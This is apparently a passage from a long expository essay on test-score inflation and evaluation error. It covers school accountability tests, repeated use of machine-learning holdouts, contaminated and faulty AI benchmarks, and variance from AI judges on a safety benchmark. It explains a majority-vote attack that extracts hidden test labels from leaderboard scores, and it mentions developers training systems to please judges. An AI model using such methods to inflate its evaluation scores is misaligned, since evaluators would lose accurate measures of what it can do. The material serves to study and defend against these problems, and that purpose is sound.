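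The scores are grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade and 0.1 is one month of schooling. In maths, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986. Its score dropped to 3.7 when the district introduced Test B, partly because Test B compared pupils with a more recent and stronger national sample. By 1990 it had recovered to 4.3, which looked to the public like rapid progress. On Test C in 1990, however, the median school scored only 3.83, four months below the 1986 result on the same test. Rescaled to more recent national norms, its score was 3.7, six months behind the district's figure for that year. Five of the 36 schools were at least a year behind.

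To check whether pupils had not bothered with a test that didn't count, the researchers gave other pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions in the same style, a few weeks after the official exam. Those scores were within a month of the official ones, so low motivation is an unlikely explanation, although the extra practice could have hidden a small effect. The result also suggests that pupils had not just memorised particular questions, because their learning carried over to new questions in the style of Test B, though much less to another maths test. Retesting with new questions from the same publisher would therefore have missed most of the inflation, much as rescoring with the same biased judge would miss the judge's bias.

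The researchers also wrote a test that covered the content of Test B with open-ended questions, and used two other districts to adjust for its greater difficulty. Pupils scored seven months lower on this test in maths and three months lower in reading. The reading results were less consistent overall. The median school had fallen four months on Test C since 1986, but in 1990 it did about as well on Test C as on Test B.

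The essay *Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that this evidence comes from one unidentified district and unidentified tests, and it disputes that high stakes inflate scores. The anonymity makes the study impossible to repeat exactly, but the study could not have been done without it. Many districts refused to take part, and one withdrew weeks before testing because of the political risk.

Later researchers could compare whole states using the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils. In Kentucky, Education Week (1998) reported, good results on the state test could earn teachers millions of dollars in bonuses statewide, and bad ones could bring outside intervention. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Koretz and Barron examined whether the state's large gains were real.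 They found, as Kane and Staiger report, that fourth-grade maths scores improved four times as much on the state test as on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, measured in standard deviations. Teachers also had doubts about the gains. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), more than half said that familiarity with the test and work with practice materials had been important in raising scores, while only 16% credited broad improvements in knowledge and skills.

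Gains on Texas's state test were so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared them with gains on NAEP. In fourth-grade reading between 1994 and 1998, white pupils improved by 0.13 standard deviations on NAEP and pupils of colour by 0.15, about the same as in the rest of the country. On the state test, the gains for different groups ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. The gap between black and white pupils was shrinking quickly on the state test but widening slightly on NAEP. A ceiling on the state test may explain part of this difference, because strong pupils who already answer nearly everything correctly cannot improve much. But a ceiling would also hold down the state test's gains, so it cannot explain why they were so large.

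Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils' maths scores on the state test had a correlation of 0.46 with their scores on a separate maths test. Between school averages the correlation was only 0.02, although averages usually correlate more strongly than individual scores, and school averages on the three added tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another. With 20 schools, the 95% interval around 0.02 runs from about −0.43 to 0.46, so the true correlation could be moderate but is unlikely to be as high as those among the added tests. A school's average on the state test may have depended on how much it drilled its pupils as well as on how much maths they knew. The researchers were reluctant to generalise because they had not chosen the schools to be representative.

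### What the gap between two tests can prove

NAEP works as a held-out evaluator because schools have almost no way to optimise against it and little reason to try. It publishes no results for individual pupils or schools, each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, and teachers do not administer it to their own classes. Test C had no such protections in 1986, when it was the district's official exam. It became a useful check only after the district stopped using it and teachers stopped preparing for it. Likewise, a test's good record from a time when nothing depended on its scores is weak evidence that it will still work once bonuses depend on them. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), from the handbook of the National Council on Measurement in Education, supports this point and extends it to the many derived scores in modern accountability systems.

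A gap between the two tests shows that some of the gain failed to carry over, but it doesn't show why. The most innocent explanation is that the tests cover different things. Kentucky's test emphasized general problem-solving and NAEP emphasized specific mathematical knowledge, so a school that taught Kentucky's curriculum well should have improved more on Kentucky's test. The four-to-one ratio therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of the gain was false. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) list several possible reasons why state trends and NAEP trends diverge, including differences in content and curriculum, teaching to the test, selecting which pupils or teachers take part, and cheating.

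Low effort on a test without stakes is a weaker explanation for a difference in gains, because if pupils make equally little effort every year, their scores are too low but the trend is right. Changes in who takes the test are more worrying because they can distort the trend on either test. A state can raise its average by excluding more pupils with disabilities or making weak pupils repeat a grade.

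Some of the gains came from cheating. Jacob and Levitt (2002) searched the records of Chicago elementary schools for classes in which unusually many pupils gave the same string of answers and scores rose unexpectedly, then fell back. The fall suggests cheating because pupils who had really learned something should not lose it all the next year. According to Kane and Staiger, Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating by teachers or administrators affected 4% to 5% of classroom test scores. Cheating on that scale is serious, but it could not by itself explain gains across most of a state's schools.

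### Evidence of real learning

NAEP also provides the best evidence that some gains under accountability were real. North Carolina and Texas both had prominent accountability systems. Between 1992 and 2000, NAEP maths scores rose by about 0.6 standard deviations in North Carolina in both fourth and eighth grade, and in Texas by about 0.5 in fourth grade and 0.3 in eighth. The national rise was a little under 0.25 in fourth grade and 0.2 in eighth. Klein and colleagues, who doubted the Texas miracle, also found that fourth-grade maths had improved substantially more in Texas than in the country as a whole.

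North Carolina had meanwhile increased the share of pupils it excluded from NAEP by more than any other state, to 13%. Kane and Staiger calculated that leaving out all these pupils could have raised the average by at most 0.25 standard deviations, even if every one of them would have scored below everyone else. Eighth-grade maths scores had grown by 0.42 standard deviations more than the national average, so exclusions could not explain the whole difference. Hoff (1999) reported in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that a similar check on excluded pupils in Kentucky supported the state's rise in fourth-grade reading between 1994 and 1998.

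It is harder to show that accountability caused these improvements. Kentucky adopted it early, but its NAEP gains were close to the national average. Ohio made impressive gains in maths without attaching money to scores. North Carolina began paying bonuses in 1997, and its scores rose no faster in the three years after 1996 than in the three years before. Accountability also had drawbacks that maths and reading scores would not show. Kentucky tested science in fourth grade and maths in fifth, and teachers spent more time on each subject in the grade where it was tested. In Chicago, science and social studies scores levelled off or fell after the district began judging schools on reading and maths.

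Even so, a small real effect could be worth the money. Using estimates of how much more pupils with higher scores go on to earn, Kane and Staiger calculated that California's annual incentives of $114 per pupil would pay for themselves if true achievement rose by just 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations. If only a quarter of a reported gain were real, the reported gain would need to be 0.04 to 0.08. This calculation leaves out the harm to untested subjects, and an effect that small would be very hard to detect. Such data will probably do little to change the minds of people who already assume that incentives work, or that they don't. There is fairly strong evidence of real learning in North Carolina and Texas, but only weak evidence that bonuses and sanctions produced it.

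### Whether publishing intervals changed anything

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter wanted any league table the government continued to publish to carry a "health warning". Sixteen years later, Foley and Goldstein (2012) still recommended prominent health warnings in *Measuring success*, a report for the British Academy, and found that good evidence about league tables was lacking. Nobody seems to have shown that parents, newspapers or officials used the tables differently when intervals were printed beside the scores.

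New York's reports on surgeons are one discouraging example. The state's 1993 report gave a 95% confidence interval for every surgeon's adjusted death rate, and most of the intervals that Goldstein and Spiegelhalter reproduce include the state average. Two years later, the *New York Times* was still reporting on how the "death-rate rankings" had shaken the profession, and it quoted the surgeon ranked last of 87, who wanted to tell the next person in that position not to panic.

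Uncertainty influenced decisions more when officials wrote it into the rules for acting on scores. North Carolina sent assistance teams only to schools whose results fell short of the state's standard by a statistically significant margin, which spared some very small schools that had probably just had a bad year. Congress also changed No Child Left Behind's requirements for schools after seeing how much their scores fluctuated.

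## Test sets that are used many times

A school gets one official test result a year, but a machine-learning team can score its models on the same test questions every day. Researchers usually split their data into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set or holdout, which they use to score it. Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions, publishes the test examples without their answers, and participants submit predictions and get a score back. They can't copy the answers, but every score reveals a little about them. Adaptive overfitting occurs when someone keeps adjusting a model in response to its scores and ends up fitting it to chance features of the test set.

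### How scores reveal hidden answers

Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and the organiser returns exact scores. A participant submits "no" for every question, then changes the first answer to "yes". The right answer is "yes" if the score rises and "no" if it falls. By repeating this for each question, the participant learns every answer after 4,001 submissions without understanding any of the questions.

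*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a quicker way to get a high score. The participant submits random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote among them. On the 4,000-question test, a sheet that passes is on average only about 0.6 percentage points better than chance. The vote combines these small advantages because they all favour the same hidden answers, while the mistakes are random. If the participant submits 400 random sheets, about 200 will pass, and their majority vote will score about 57%. Best-of-K selection would reach only about 52%. On new questions, either method would score 50%.

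This difference is general. If researchers choose k models before seeing any scores and test them on n examples, the largest error in the scores is on the order of √(log k/n). If they can choose each model based on earlier scores, the error can reach the order of √(k/n). For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, these are 2.6 and 32 points, ignoring constant factors. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the guarantee for models chosen using earlier scores gives no useful bound once there are as many models as examples.

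Few researchers attack a test set deliberately, but ordinary development is similar. A team tries many changes, keeps the ones that raise the score and combines them. Kaggle limits how often teams can submit, rounds the scores, and decides the final ranking on a private part of the test set that gives no feedback during the competition. This protects the final ranking but not the public leaderboard. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places at the time, which was far too fine to stop the majority-vote attack. On 4,000 questions, the rounding would have had to be coarser than about 1.6 points.

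### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to release a new score only when it clearly beats the best one so far. The organiser chooses a margin, η, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's error rate on the hidden test set.
2. If it is lower than the best released error rate by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and release it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, show the old best again.

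Suppose the margin is one point and the best error rate so far is 20%. Submissions with error rates of 19.4% and 35% both get the reply "20%", while one with an error rate of 18.7% gets "19%".

The released figure drops by at least η each time it changes, so if η is one percentage point, the figure can change only about a hundred times, however many submissions there are. A short list of which submissions changed the figure, and what it changed to, would contain everything the participant has learned from the replies. The number of possible lists is limited, so a participant's strategy can lead to only a limited number of models. Blum and Hardt count these models and apply the usual formula for models chosen in advance to all of them at once.

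They prove that, with a suitable margin, the released figure is very likely to be within the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the lowest true error rate among the submissions so far, however many there are and whatever strategy produced them. They also prove that no method can do better than the order of √(log k/n). The guarantee covers only the best submission, so it does not contradict earlier proofs that no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen models.

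The Ladder's guarantee is weak: with 10,000 examples, 1,000 submissions and a five-point margin, the released figure is only guaranteed to be within about 16 points of the truth with 95% probability. The guarantee also assumes that the organiser drew the test examples independently from the population of interest. If each team has its own Ladder, it further assumes that nobody holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead, which avoids the assumption about accounts.

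For practical use, Blum and Hardt replaced the fixed margin with a rough significance test, in which a submission must beat the previous best by one standard error of the difference between them. They call the test's use here heuristic because the submissions may already depend on the test set. This version of the Ladder held up well in a simulated majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, where ordinary scores soon became badly wrong. They also used it to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so this result shows that the Ladder did little harm, but not that it helped.

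Small but real improvements get no credit under the Ladder. Suppose that two leading systems are tested on a benchmark of 500 problems, such as SWE-bench Verified, and that on 10% of the problems (an invented figure) one system succeeds and the other fails. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about 1.4 points. Most of the increases in SWE-bench Verified's top score in 2025 were smaller than that, so a Ladder applied to the top score would have ignored them.

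### The reusable holdout

The Ladder only answers whether a submission beats the best so far. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, wanted analysts to be able to ask many kinds of question about a hidden dataset, such as whether a certain variable predicts the outcome. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, needs a training set that the analyst can inspect freely and a holdout set that the analyst cannot see. Whoever runs it also sets a threshold, such as one or four points, and a budget. Each query asks for an average of values between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct predictions, and the algorithm handles it in these steps:

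1. Compute the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. Compare the gap between them with the threshold, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, return the training average.
4. If the gap is larger, return the holdout average with some noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

An analyst whose finding holds up therefore learns only that the two sets roughly agree. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one member. With this noise, replacing any single holdout example would barely change the probability of any sequence of answers, so the analyst cannot learn much about particular examples and fit a model to them.

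The guarantee is that, with a probability chosen in advance, every answer is within a tolerance τ of the true population average until the budget runs out. The analyst uses up the budget only by overfitting, which here means asking about a quantity whose training average is more than τ/2 from its population average. The holdout has to grow with the logarithm of the number of queries, and roughly with the square root of the budget when the budget is large. A holdout of n examples can therefore support a number of queries exponential in n, as long as the budget grows more slowly than n². The guarantee holds however the analyst chooses queries, provided the holdout examples are independent draws from the population.

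The constants in the proof require too much data to be practical. For 1,000 queries, a tolerance of five points and 95% probability, the formula requires about seven million holdout examples to allow a single overfitted query. Dwork and colleagues write that they did not intend these settings for direct use, and they used looser ones in their own experiment.

That experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the best 500. The resulting classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes. When the analyst could access the holdout only through Thresholdout,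 the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true accuracy. When 20 of the attributes carried some information, the analyst still found a good classifier. The looser settings worked in this simple case, but the theorem does not cover them.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same test images for almost ten years. This gave good reason to expect adaptive overfitting on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

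Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error could explain only about one point of the drop.

Recht and colleagues distinguish two other possible causes. Models may have adapted to the old test images, or the new images may be harder. Newer models' advantage over older ones grew on the new images. If adaptation were the main cause, it should have shrunk, because newer models had more opportunity to adapt. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was about 1.11 times the old accuracy, minus 20.2 points, so a model that had improved from 70% to 80% on the old test would have improved from about 57.5% to 68.6% on the new one. On CIFAR-10, each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one. The order of the models hardly changed on either dataset.

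There was also direct evidence that the new images were harder. The researchers had recorded how many workers agreed that each photograph showed its category, and they built two more ImageNet test sets from photographs with more agreement. Compared with the original test set, accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main new set, 3.2 points lower on the next, and 2.1 points higher on the set with the most agreement. Even when all the photographs have correct labels, as they did here, a detail of how people select them can change the score by 14 points, about as much as the range of accuracies among nearly all the modern models in the study.

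The main new set was supposed to match the original in worker agreement. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was biased. About ten workers had judged each candidate photograph, and a photograph that looks easy on ten votes is, on average, somewhat harder than it looks, because some of the agreement is due to chance. After they measured agreement again and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

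This matters because comparing older and newer models cannot detect overfitting that inflated every model's score by the same amount. Repeated use of the test set could have had that effect without shrinking the newer models' advantage, and Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out. After the correction, such overfitting could explain at most a few points.

### Overfitting in Kaggle competitions

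Kaggle's private scores avoid this difficulty because Kaggle usually splits one test set at random into public and private parts. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Earlier researchers had been more worried about overfitting. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which introduced the theory behind Thresholdout, cites Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting.

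The larger study found little overfitting to reused test sets. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within two points, and it was negative about as often as positive. Of the five competitions with larger gaps, one had not split its test set at random, one had data from only seven people, and three had very small test sets. In the four most popular competitions, one of which received over 35,000 submissions, the gap was about one point or less among the top tenth of submissions, which had probably adapted most to the public test set.

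Some overfitting probably did occur. Gaps too large to be likely by chance occurred more often than they should have, and most often among the top submissions. But some of the test sets had more than a million examples, and at that size a statistically significant gap can be too small to matter. Roelofs and colleagues did not study changes in rank, because many submissions with nearly equal scores can change places by chance alone. They suggest using at least about 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting, but say that a reliable recommendation would need more research.

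This is much better evidence than the earlier anecdotes, but it comes from competitions in which Kaggle limited how often teams could submit. It doesn't show what would happen if an automated search could query the test set a million times. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied automated tuning of model settings, which can end with settings that do worse on new data than some the search had already found. This happened to some degree in about 40% of the tuning runs. Scoring each candidate on several different splits of the data, instead of one fixed holdout, reduced the problem substantially.

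### Why repeated use did so little harm

Researchers have explained the gap between the theory and these results in several ways. Blum and Hardt suggest that many people use a test set only to check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best, and so behave as if a Ladder were in place even though they can see every score.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that similarity between models reduces the harm from reusing a test set. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% for models of the same accuracy whose mistakes were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' errors, which would reduce the score inflation from picking the best of several equally good models by about a third. In their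 analysis, similarity roughly quadrupled the number of models that researchers could safely test, provided the models were chosen in advance. Even without accounting for similarity, the usual formula allowed 257,397 such models on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, with every score within one percentage point of the true accuracy. Simply choosing the best of many models was therefore never a serious threat to a test set of that size.

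Feldman, Frostig and Hardt argue in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) that having many categories also makes a reused test set harder to overfit. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one on a yes-or-no question, but leaves 999 possibilities when there are a thousand categories, as in ImageNet.

Mania and colleagues expect that the full explanation combines several of these. They all depend on how people happened to use the test sets, and none would stop someone determined to exploit one. They are also less reassuring about current AI benchmarks, many of which have only a few hundred questions.

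### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Adaptive overfitting can happen even when developers see only the scores. A separate problem arises if the test's questions and answers get into a model's training data, because the model can then do well the first time anyone tests it. The Ladder and Thresholdout do not protect against this, since they limit only what developers can learn from scores. Such leaks are hard to avoid for language models, whose developers train them on much of the public internet. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. That result is very unlikely to be due to chance, though a difference in difficulty might have contributed.

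A fresh test in the same style is a better check. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems resembling those in GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school mathematics. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new set, GSM1k. For a model that gets about 75% right, the difference between the two tests has a standard error of nearly two points, so the largest drop among many models is probably partly due to chance. The drops in several families of models are harder to attribute to chance, because they occurred at almost every model size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's own problems also tended to drop further, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems. The leading models of the time showed little sign of this.

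A benchmark can also be wrong about which answers are correct. On SWE-bench Verified, a model has to change the code of an open-source project, and automated tests decide whether the change works. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of the 138 of its 500 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. Its audit of SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, also found faulty tests.

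The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that were difficult for models, and faulty tests can make a problem difficult. But even if all the other problems are sound, the 82 faulty ones are 16% of the full 500, which is many times the gap that usually separates the leading systems.

Leaks and faulty tests also make each other worse. If a test accepts only a function with a particular name that the problem description doesn't mention, a capable model that has never seen the problem will probably fail, while a model that remembers the original solution will pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may then reflect better memory rather than greater skill. The same faults would weaken any study that uses held-out tests to check code chosen by an automated judge.

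OpenAI's models compete on both benchmarks, so it had an interest in what the audits found. A developer might be quicker to find fault with a benchmark on which its lead is shrinking. Other people can still check the findings by running a disputed test against a correct solution to see whether the solution fails, so OpenAI's interest isn't a reason to dismiss them. But it would be better to have an auditor with no competing models, and an audit that includes a random sample of the problems that models usually solve.

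### Keeping the test private

Secret questions are less likely to get into training data. In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues argue that secrecy could also change what developers choose to work on. They model an evaluator who wants AI models to do well on every task that matters to society but knows about only some of those tasks. The developer wants the highest score and may know about tasks the evaluator doesn't. A "task" here can be a whole kind of ability, so a developer can specialise in the tested tasks without seeing a test question.

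If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer gains nothing by working on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no such scheme can guarantee the best result for society when the evaluator's knowledge is incomplete. They then consider an evaluator who keeps the set secret and scores each model on one task drawn from it at random. The developer's best response is to do well on average across the tasks it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

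Society's loss then depends on how far the developer's expectations differ from what matters. The loss is at most 4B times the total variation distance between the two, where B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task. This distance runs from 0 for identical weights to 1 for weights that do not overlap. The loss can never exceed B, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below a quarter. The argument also holds only if the developer overestimates the evaluator. Once a developer works out that the evaluator cannot test for some dangerous behaviour, the random draw gives it no reason to prevent that behaviour.

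A score based on one random task is also very noisy. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, its result will typically be off by about 20 points. Drawing 25 tasks out of 1,000 cuts this to about four points, but developers then see 25 tasks every round and gradually learn what the evaluator tests. The bound on society's loss after t rounds of k tasks each, drawn from N tasks, is 4B × kt/(kt + N). With 25 tasks a round and 1,000 in total, the bound exceeds B after 14 rounds, or about three months for a weekly leaderboard. With one task a round, the bound would take more than six years to exceed B.

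New questions about the same tasks would not solve this problem, because developers would still learn which abilities count. The evaluator has to keep finding and adding new tasks. These conclusions come from a model that assumes very rational developers, and Truong and colleagues tested it only in a partly simulated experiment. Still, the model shows why replacing the questions every month can prevent memorisation but leave a benchmark narrow.

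Private benchmarks are also harder to trust. Outsiders cannot check them for faulty tests, as OpenAI could with SWE-bench Verified, or find out whether they measure what their names suggest. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken* warns of conflicts of interest when a company writes a private benchmark, ranks models on it and also sells access or advice to the firms it ranks. The essay recommends keeping the questions and answers private but publishing what the test should measure and the evidence that it does. The College Board does roughly this with the SAT, an American university admissions test. It keeps the current questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

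SAT candidates forget most of the questions, but an evaluator who tests a commercial AI model over the internet has to send every question to the company that runs it. The company can log the questions and, deliberately or not, use them in later training. It doesn't receive the answers, but its staff could work many of them out. A private test may be private only until its first use, and an evaluator who tests ten companies' models has to trust all ten. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology avoids this problem with face-recognition software by testing every vendor's algorithms in a standard environment, on data it keeps from the vendors. To get the same protection for a language model, an evaluator would need to run the model somewhere its developer could not record the questions.

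## Error bars on a safety benchmark graded by AI judges

No answer key can settle whether a chatbot's reply to a question about self-harm was safe, so AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses AI models as graders. Its official version has 12,000 secret prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as hate speech, violent crime and self-harm. In the first release, a fixed group of AI evaluators flagged unsafe replies. MLCommons has since replaced the group with an evaluator it trained itself. The public sees one of five grades for each system, from Poor to Excellent, based on how often its replies broke the rules compared with a reference model's.

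With 12,000 prompts, chance in the selection of prompts has little effect on the score. If 94% of a system's replies are safe, the usual standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06/12,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. But this figure doesn't include how much the score would change if a different AI model graded the replies, or if the same model were given reworded instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated these effects on a small sample of AILuminate prompts.

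### Splitting the variance

Messing calls the framework total evaluation error, after total survey error, an approach that treats every stage of a survey as a possible source of error. The statistics come from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests marked by human raters.

The method separates the effect of each part of the pipeline from the effects of combinations of parts. For example, one judge may be stricter than another about everything. Two judges may instead be equally strict on average but disagree about particular replies, which is an interaction between items and judges. Similarly, a new wording of the instructions may make one judge stricter and leave another unchanged.

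Suppose an evaluator averages the verdicts on N items, using V wordings of the instructions and M judges. Leaving out some smaller terms, the variance of the average score is

v(item)/N + v(prompt)/V + v(judge)/M + v(item, prompt)/(N × V) + v(item, judge)/(N × M) + v(prompt, judge)/(V × M) + v(rest)/(N × V × M),

where v(item) is the variance between items, v(item, judge) is the variance from their interaction, and so on. The last term covers whatever the others miss, including the chance that a judge gives a different verdict when it sees the same reply again. Doubling the number of items halves every term with N in it. The terms for prompts, for judges and for the two together stay the same.

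### Three judges and 141 replies

Messing took 36 of AILuminate's public demonstration prompts and collected replies from four models: GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Excluding three refusals left 141 prompt-reply pairs. Three language models then judged the pairs repeatedly under different wordings of the instructions. About 94% of verdicts were "safe". Most of the variation came from a few borderline replies, where the judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate.

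| Source of variation | Share of the variance of the average score | Shrinks with more items? |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 43.8% | No |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% | Yes |
| Items and judges in combination | 16.7% | Yes |
| Prompts and judges in combination | 12.4% | No |
| All other sources | about 6% | Some do |

The three sources that involve judges account for 73% of the variance. When Messing left out one judge at a time, the figure ranged from 68% to 83%, so the result does not depend on any single judge. With the same prompts and judges, at least 56% of the variance would remain however many items were added, so adding items could cut the standard error by at most about a quarter.

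After estimating the separate variances, Messing could use the formula to predict the precision of other designs. The cheapest design grades each of the 141 items once, using one judge and one prompt wording. Three judges and three wordings would cut its standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, which is still only 1,269 verdicts. Adding two more wordings and grading everything eight times would cost 120 times as much as the cheapest design, but would cut the error by only another 5%. An evaluator with a fixed budget could use fewer items and more judges, but this would cut the error by just 9%, so most of the improvement requires spending more. Averaging over judges and prompts also leaves a developer less noise to exploit by submitting many variants of a model.

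Adding judges is not always the right remedy. Messing ran a similar analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that is scored with an answer key instead of a judge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and the wording of the prompt for under 3%. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on more questions first and then on more wordings. Messing recommends a small pilot to find out where the variation lies. The suggested minimum is 30 items, three wordings and five repeats, or 450 calls to a model. This covers only one judge, so it cannot measure disagreement between judges. A pilot with three judges would take 1,350 calls.

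Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5% of the variance on AILuminate, but changes to prompts can have larger effects. Messing's rewordings kept the task and the answer format fixed. Other researchers whom Messing cites changed only the formatting of prompts and saw a model's accuracy vary by up to 76 points.

### Why more data made the intervals worse

A confidence interval that ignores the judges becomes less trustworthy as the test grows. Suppose that 94% of a system's replies are safe on average over all suitable judges, and that the figure varies from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented number). An evaluator picks one judge and computes the usual 95% interval from the items alone. The table shows what happens with a small and a large test:

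| Number of items | Reported interval | Interval needed for 95% coverage | Actual coverage of the reported interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141 | ±3.9 points | ±5.5 points | 83% |
| 12,000 | ±0.4 points | ±3.9 points | 17% |

The larger test's estimate typically has a smaller error. But the reported interval shrinks much faster than the error, because it narrows around this one judge's score.

Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users choose between two models' answers. In a simulation, AI judges graded samples of these matches, and the average over three judges and five prompt wordings was treated as the correct result. As the samples grew, the share of ordinary 95% intervals that contained the correct result fell to 78%. Intervals that accounted for variation between judges and prompts kept their 95% coverage, because they stopped narrowing once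 the remaining error came from the choice of judge and prompt.

If the errors are roughly normal, 78% coverage from a nominal 95% interval means the true standard error was about 1.6 times the reported one. The gap was larger in Messing's analyses of safety and of political ideology, where the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. By the same calculation, a nominal 95% interval in those analyses would contain the correct value about 44% to 64% of the time.

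Messing also checked the AI verdicts on the Arena data against the users' own votes, in matches where the user had picked a winner. When the judges rated each answer on a scale, a single judge agreed with the user 67.0% of the time, and the average over judges and wordings agreed 74.9% of the time. When the judges chose directly between the two answers, averaging raised agreement from 68.3% to 71.9%. If the goal is to match users' preferences, averaging made these verdicts more accurate as well as more stable. There was no such check on AILuminate.

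### Strictness, favouritism and shared mistakes

The 43.8% share for judges matters more to someone who wants to know how safe a system is than to someone choosing between two systems graded by the same judges. Suppose a lenient judge flags 4% of one system's replies and 6% of another's, while a strict judge flags 8% and 10%. The strict judge's rates are higher for both systems, but the first system's rate is two points lower under either judge. AILuminate's comparison with a reference model probably removes some of the effect of a judge's general strictness in the same way.

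The comparison fails if the strict judge flags 8% for the first system and 7% for the second, perhaps because it penalizes the first system's style. That would be an interaction between systems and judges, which Messing notes the decomposition leaves out. The corrected intervals can therefore be too wide for comparing systems if the judges differ only in overall strictness, and too narrow if a judge's strictness depends on the system.

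Disagreement between judges reveals only the mistakes they don't share. Suppose each judge has a bias with a standard deviation of 4 points and any two judges' biases have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging three judges leaves an error of about 3.3 points. An evaluator who estimates this error from the judges' disagreement, as if their biases were unrelated, will get only about 1.6 points. In the extreme case, all three judges approve the same coded insult and the calculated error is zero. Developers can also train a system to please a judge, and disagreement between judges may not reveal this.

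Messing says that the framework measures reliability, not validity. To learn which judge is right, an evaluator needs human labels or cases with known answers. The intervals also assume that the items cover what the test is meant to measure. If a toxicity test has no coded hate speech, better grading will make the score more precise, but the score will still leave out that kind of toxicity.

The panel also has only three judges. Messing treats them as a deliberate choice, not a random sample, but the intervals include an allowance for new judges. If the three were a random sample from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true variance between judges would run from about a quarter to 40 times the estimate. If the evaluator cares only about this panel, the intervals are too wide. In Messing's simulations of that case, nominal 95% intervals contained the correct value 99% to 100%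 of the time.

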